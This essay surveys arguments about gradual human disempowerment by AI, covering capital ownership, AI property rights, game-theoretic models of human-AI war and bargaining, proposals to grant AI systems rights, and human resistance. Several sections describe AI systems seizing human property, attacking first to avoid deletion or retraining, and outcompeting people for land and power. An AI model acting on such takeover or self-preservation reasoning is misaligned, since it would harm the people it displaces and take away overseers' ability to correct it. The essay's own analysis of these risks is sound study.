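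Insurance wouldn't help the tenants, because outbidding them is legal. A court will make a company pay if its truck hits a pedestrian, but not if its purchases make land unaffordable. A government that answered to voters could still protect the tenants through planning laws or subsidies. Apes had neither money nor votes, so competition between logging companies didn't protect them.

### Living on capital

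Someone who can't earn a wage may still own shares or land, as many retired people do. If people own the whole economy when AI systems take over its work, perhaps they could live on the profits indefinitely.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people who own capital to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which the new industries needed in huge amounts. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had become a minor force. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new firms. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they didn't have to sell large stakes to aristocrats.

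Today's owners could have the same trouble. An index fund buys a share of every large listed company, but not of the start-ups that may replace them. Owners also know much less than managers about what goes on inside a firm, and AI managers would widen that gap.

Even if only a small part of the gains on people's capital goes to AI systems that hold their own property, people's share of the economy will shrink over time. Suppose people own everything at first, and half of those gains go to AI systems each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, people would be about 58 times as rich but own less than 6% of the economy. The essay accepts that people might live in great abundance while their share shrinks towards zero. Their safety would then depend on whether the owners of the rest kept respecting their property rights.

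One weakness of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost out to other humans. As long as the law treats AI systems as property, any gains that today's owners fail to keep go to founders, managers or other people, and humanity as a whole still owns everything. The essay therefore recommends against allowing AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that existing powers will become more entrenched, because AI that replaces labour makes factories and data centres more important relative to people. That also gives society less reason to care about people. The two essays disagree about whether today's owners will keep their position, but neither gives much reason for hope about people who own almost nothing.

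### Would AI systems respect human property?

Even owners who can't defend their property might be safe if seizing it would frighten other owners. *The case for AI property rights* asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which it puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. Its main answer is that owners everywhere would then fear being next and stop investing. It cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops, and the economy collapsed.

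By the same reasoning, AI systems that own property should hesitate to take it from people, even if human labour has become worthless. This argument applies only if the AI systems are disunited, because a single AI that controlled everything would have nobody to reassure. According to the essay, the protection would also fail if AI systems coordinated so well that they no longer needed property law, or if they agreed that only AI systems may own things.

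The rule that excludes humans is the most worrying of these, because humans have often lived by a similar one. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, people did not respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, of humans from other cultures. *The case for AI property rights* replies that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands until 1948. The essay counts the British settlement of Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything benefited the conquerors, and regards the American removal of the Cherokee as a mistake that made other Native nations distrust American offers.

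But the Cherokee case also counts against the essay. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west. Thousands died. White Americans still had secure titles to their own land and went on investing. So a stronger side can take one group's property without frightening its own members, as long as they can tell they don't belong to that group. Machines would be able to tell themselves apart from humans at least as easily.

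The essay attributes the Cherokees' removal partly to the federal government's inability to keep settlers off their land. Federal promises gave the Cherokees little protection if the government couldn't control Georgia. In the same way, an agreement with one AI-run company would not bind its rivals.

The line between humans and AI systems might blur if they spent decades working together in the same firms. Taking the humans' shares would then disrupt businesses that AI systems also owned. This is a reason to think humans would keep their property longer if AI develops slowly.

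### When both sides prefer a deal

Most conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of conflict to humans and AI systems. Let p be the AI side's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the disputed resources that the war would destroy. If they fight, the AI side can expect p(1 − d) of the resources and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful split leaves an extra d to share.

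| AI side's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least that people would accept | Most that the AI side would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be terrible for people. In the last row, people get at most 2% of the resources, whereas farming alone now uses about a third of the world's land.

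Some deals fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, each expects 56% from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein considers such disagreement unusually likely between humans and AI systems, because there is no earlier war between them to learn from, test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and both sides have reason to bluff.

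Deals can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the disputed resources yield 100 a year for ten years, and a war would destroy 20% of what remains and give the winner the rest. People have a 50% chance of winning this year but only 10% from next year on. If they fight now, they can expect 400. If they wait, they can expect at most 172. The AI side could give them all of this year's 100, but next year it would only have to offer the 72 they could expect from fighting then. So people do better to attack now, even though both sides would prefer an even split that gave each 500. The AI side can't credibly promise that split, because next year it will have no reason to honour it.

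Goldstein cites research suggesting that bargaining can keep up with a gradual shift in power, and that sudden jumps are more dangerous. But a gradual shift could be peaceful and still ruin people. They would concede slightly more each year, and fighting would not be worth it in any single year.

The model treats each side as one party. Goldstein argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government to go to war, since loosely coordinated systems could fight a guerrilla war or a civil war in a weak state. A disunited side has more difficulty making peace, because someone has to promise on behalf of all its members and make them comply.

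### Giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Promises between people and AI systems would be easier to trust if courts enforced them. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain any AI system it owns. A capable system with different goals would expect this and have reason to attack first, and people who foresaw that would have reason to attack even earlier.

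In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine design. If each deal gives each side 3, then 1,667 deals would give each side 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

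If the two sides valued future gains less, more deals would not always make up for it, though Salib and Goldstein say they generally would. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trade is worth more only if the reduction is below 0.06% per deal. The same limit applies to the risk, at each step, that trade will end. Parties that trade thousands of times a day could easily stay below it, but an AI could not if it expected people to run out of useful things to sell.

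Suspicion can stop trade even when both sides would gain from it. If a long series of deals is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If the series is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17%.

The argument also depends on people having something to sell. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers, even if its robots could do the job better. But Salib and Goldstein accept that if the AI is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

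There is evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with one another have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases each group could still gain from dealing with the other, so this is weak evidence about what would happen once people have nothing left to offer.

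The larger problem for the comparison with apes is that the model has a single AI player, which either attacks or trades. Most of the humans who displaced apes neither attacked them nor traded with them. An AI-run firm could keep every contract it signed with people and still buy the land they live on. Letting AI systems own property might even speed this up by adding buyers.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, would accept much of that competition. He argues that AI systems with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people. Salib and Goldstein, who are more cautious, would deny AI systems the rights to copy themselves, improve themselves and keep secrets, and would make other rights conditional on not building up power to harm people. Such rules would have to hold in every country where AI systems could do business. Rights might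 well prevent a war with an AI that would otherwise see no alternative to fighting, but the case that they would prevent gradual displacement is much weaker.

### Fighting back

People can also resist. Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out opposition, and points to earlier resistance to new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers with threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes and feeding bad data to AI models. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

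He also expects some people to defend AI. Workers at AI companies, their suppliers and others who depend on the industry could form a powerful bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by the people who lost their jobs. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off such a conflict before the technology arrives, and he calls this break a social singularity.

Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but the history he cites is mixed. Troops and hangings largely ended the textile workers' revolt, while the farm labourers did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, perhaps because they saved farmers little while labour was cheap. Resistance to AI would be harder if the machines were much cheaper than people, and it would have to come early, while employers still needed the strikers.

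If people in one country succeed in rejecting AI, other countries may carry on with it. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. The EU has allowed very little farming of genetically modified crops since the late 1990s, while American farmers adopted them widely. Europe has managed well enough, but it gave up only a modest advantage. A country that rejects AI could give up much more. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that rejects AI grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 10%. After 20 years the second economy is 4.5 times as large and can pay for a much bigger army.

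Japan's rulers kept out most foreigners for two centuries, starting in the 1630s. In 1853 American warships arrived, some of them powered by steam, and Japan soon had to open its ports. A country that restricts AI at home could protect its workers and elections for some time, but it could not protect its borders from outsiders with more advanced technology.

A country might do better if it could also slow down its rivals. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a decision in the Netherlands can affect AI developers everywhere. Few countries have such leverage, and their rivals have strong reasons to escape it.

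### Unity among the threatened

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people and a movement that wants to deploy it without such limits. The first has m groups and the second has n. The second is s times as strong in total, and each movement divides its strength equally among its groups. The groups fight one battle at a time, and the stronger group is more likely to win. The first movement wins the conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and loses once it has lost m more than it has won. With k = sm/n, which is how many times stronger an opposing group is, its chance of winning is

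q = (1 − kᵐ)/(1 − kᵐ⁺ⁿ),

or m/(m + n) if k = 1. The table shows some results.

| Opposing movement | People united | People in two groups | People in five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong, in ten groups | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Five times as strong, united | 17% | 10% | 4% |
| Five times as strong, in ten groups | 50% | 17% | 0.01% |

People facing a weak opponent do slightly better if they are divided, because one lost battle doesn't defeat them all. But Park and Tegmark prove that unity is best whenever the opponent is strong enough.

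In the model, rivalry among the strong also helps the weak when the weak are united. If the stronger movement splits into ten groups, a united human movement's chances triple. But if humans are split into five groups, the same split among their opponents makes their chances far worse, because each opposing group is still two and a half times as strong as each human group and there are ten of them to beat.

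The result depends on the groups fighting one at a time. Apes faced loggers, hunters and farmers at once, and they could not win any fight that would have weakened the next logging company.

People who unite make a sacrifice immediately, while the benefits come later. Suppose uniting would raise the chance of success from 17% to 50%, and that joining requires a sacrifice equal to two years of the benefits of winning. Someone who values each year about 5% less than the one before should join, but someone who values it 22% less should not. People also stay out if they think the cause is hopeless or that the threat won't reach them. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists in 2022, many of whom thought fears about image-making AI were overblown. A year later the systems had improved enough to take away many artists' income.

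Uniting is also harder for people because both movements are made up of humans. A pension fund may own shares in the company that replaces its members, and a government may fear a foreign rival more than its own AI systems.

### Apes, colonised peoples and people facing AI

| | Apes | Colonised peoples | People facing AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stronger side need them? | Hardly, apart from tourism and research | Often, for labour, taxes or soldiers, but less where settlers mainly wanted land | Yes, for almost everything at present, but perhaps not later |
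| Can they bargain? | No | Yes, though many treaties failed when power shifted or settlers ignored them | Yes, though perhaps nobody could make a promise that bound all AI systems |
| Do they have legal standing? | Only the protection that humans choose to give them | Some, but often without enforcement | Yes, and they write the laws, as long as someone enforces them |
| Can they unite? | No | Sometimes, though colonisers recruited some groups against others | Yes, but many people own AI firms or depend on them |

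People facing AI are better placed on all four points than most colonised peoples were, at least for now. Dependence may matter most. In India, the British Empire relied on local taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave Indian nationalists power when they organised boycotts and refused to cooperate. In Tasmania, which the empire also ruled, settlers wanted land for sheep and needed little from the Aboriginal inhabitants, most of whom died within a few decades, though their descendants live there today. India also had a far larger population, so dependence can't explain the whole difference.

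The other three advantages could weaken as dependence on people ends. People would have less to bargain with, and owners of AI firms would have less reason to side with people they no longer employed. Court rulings would protect people only if whoever commanded the automated police chose to enforce them.
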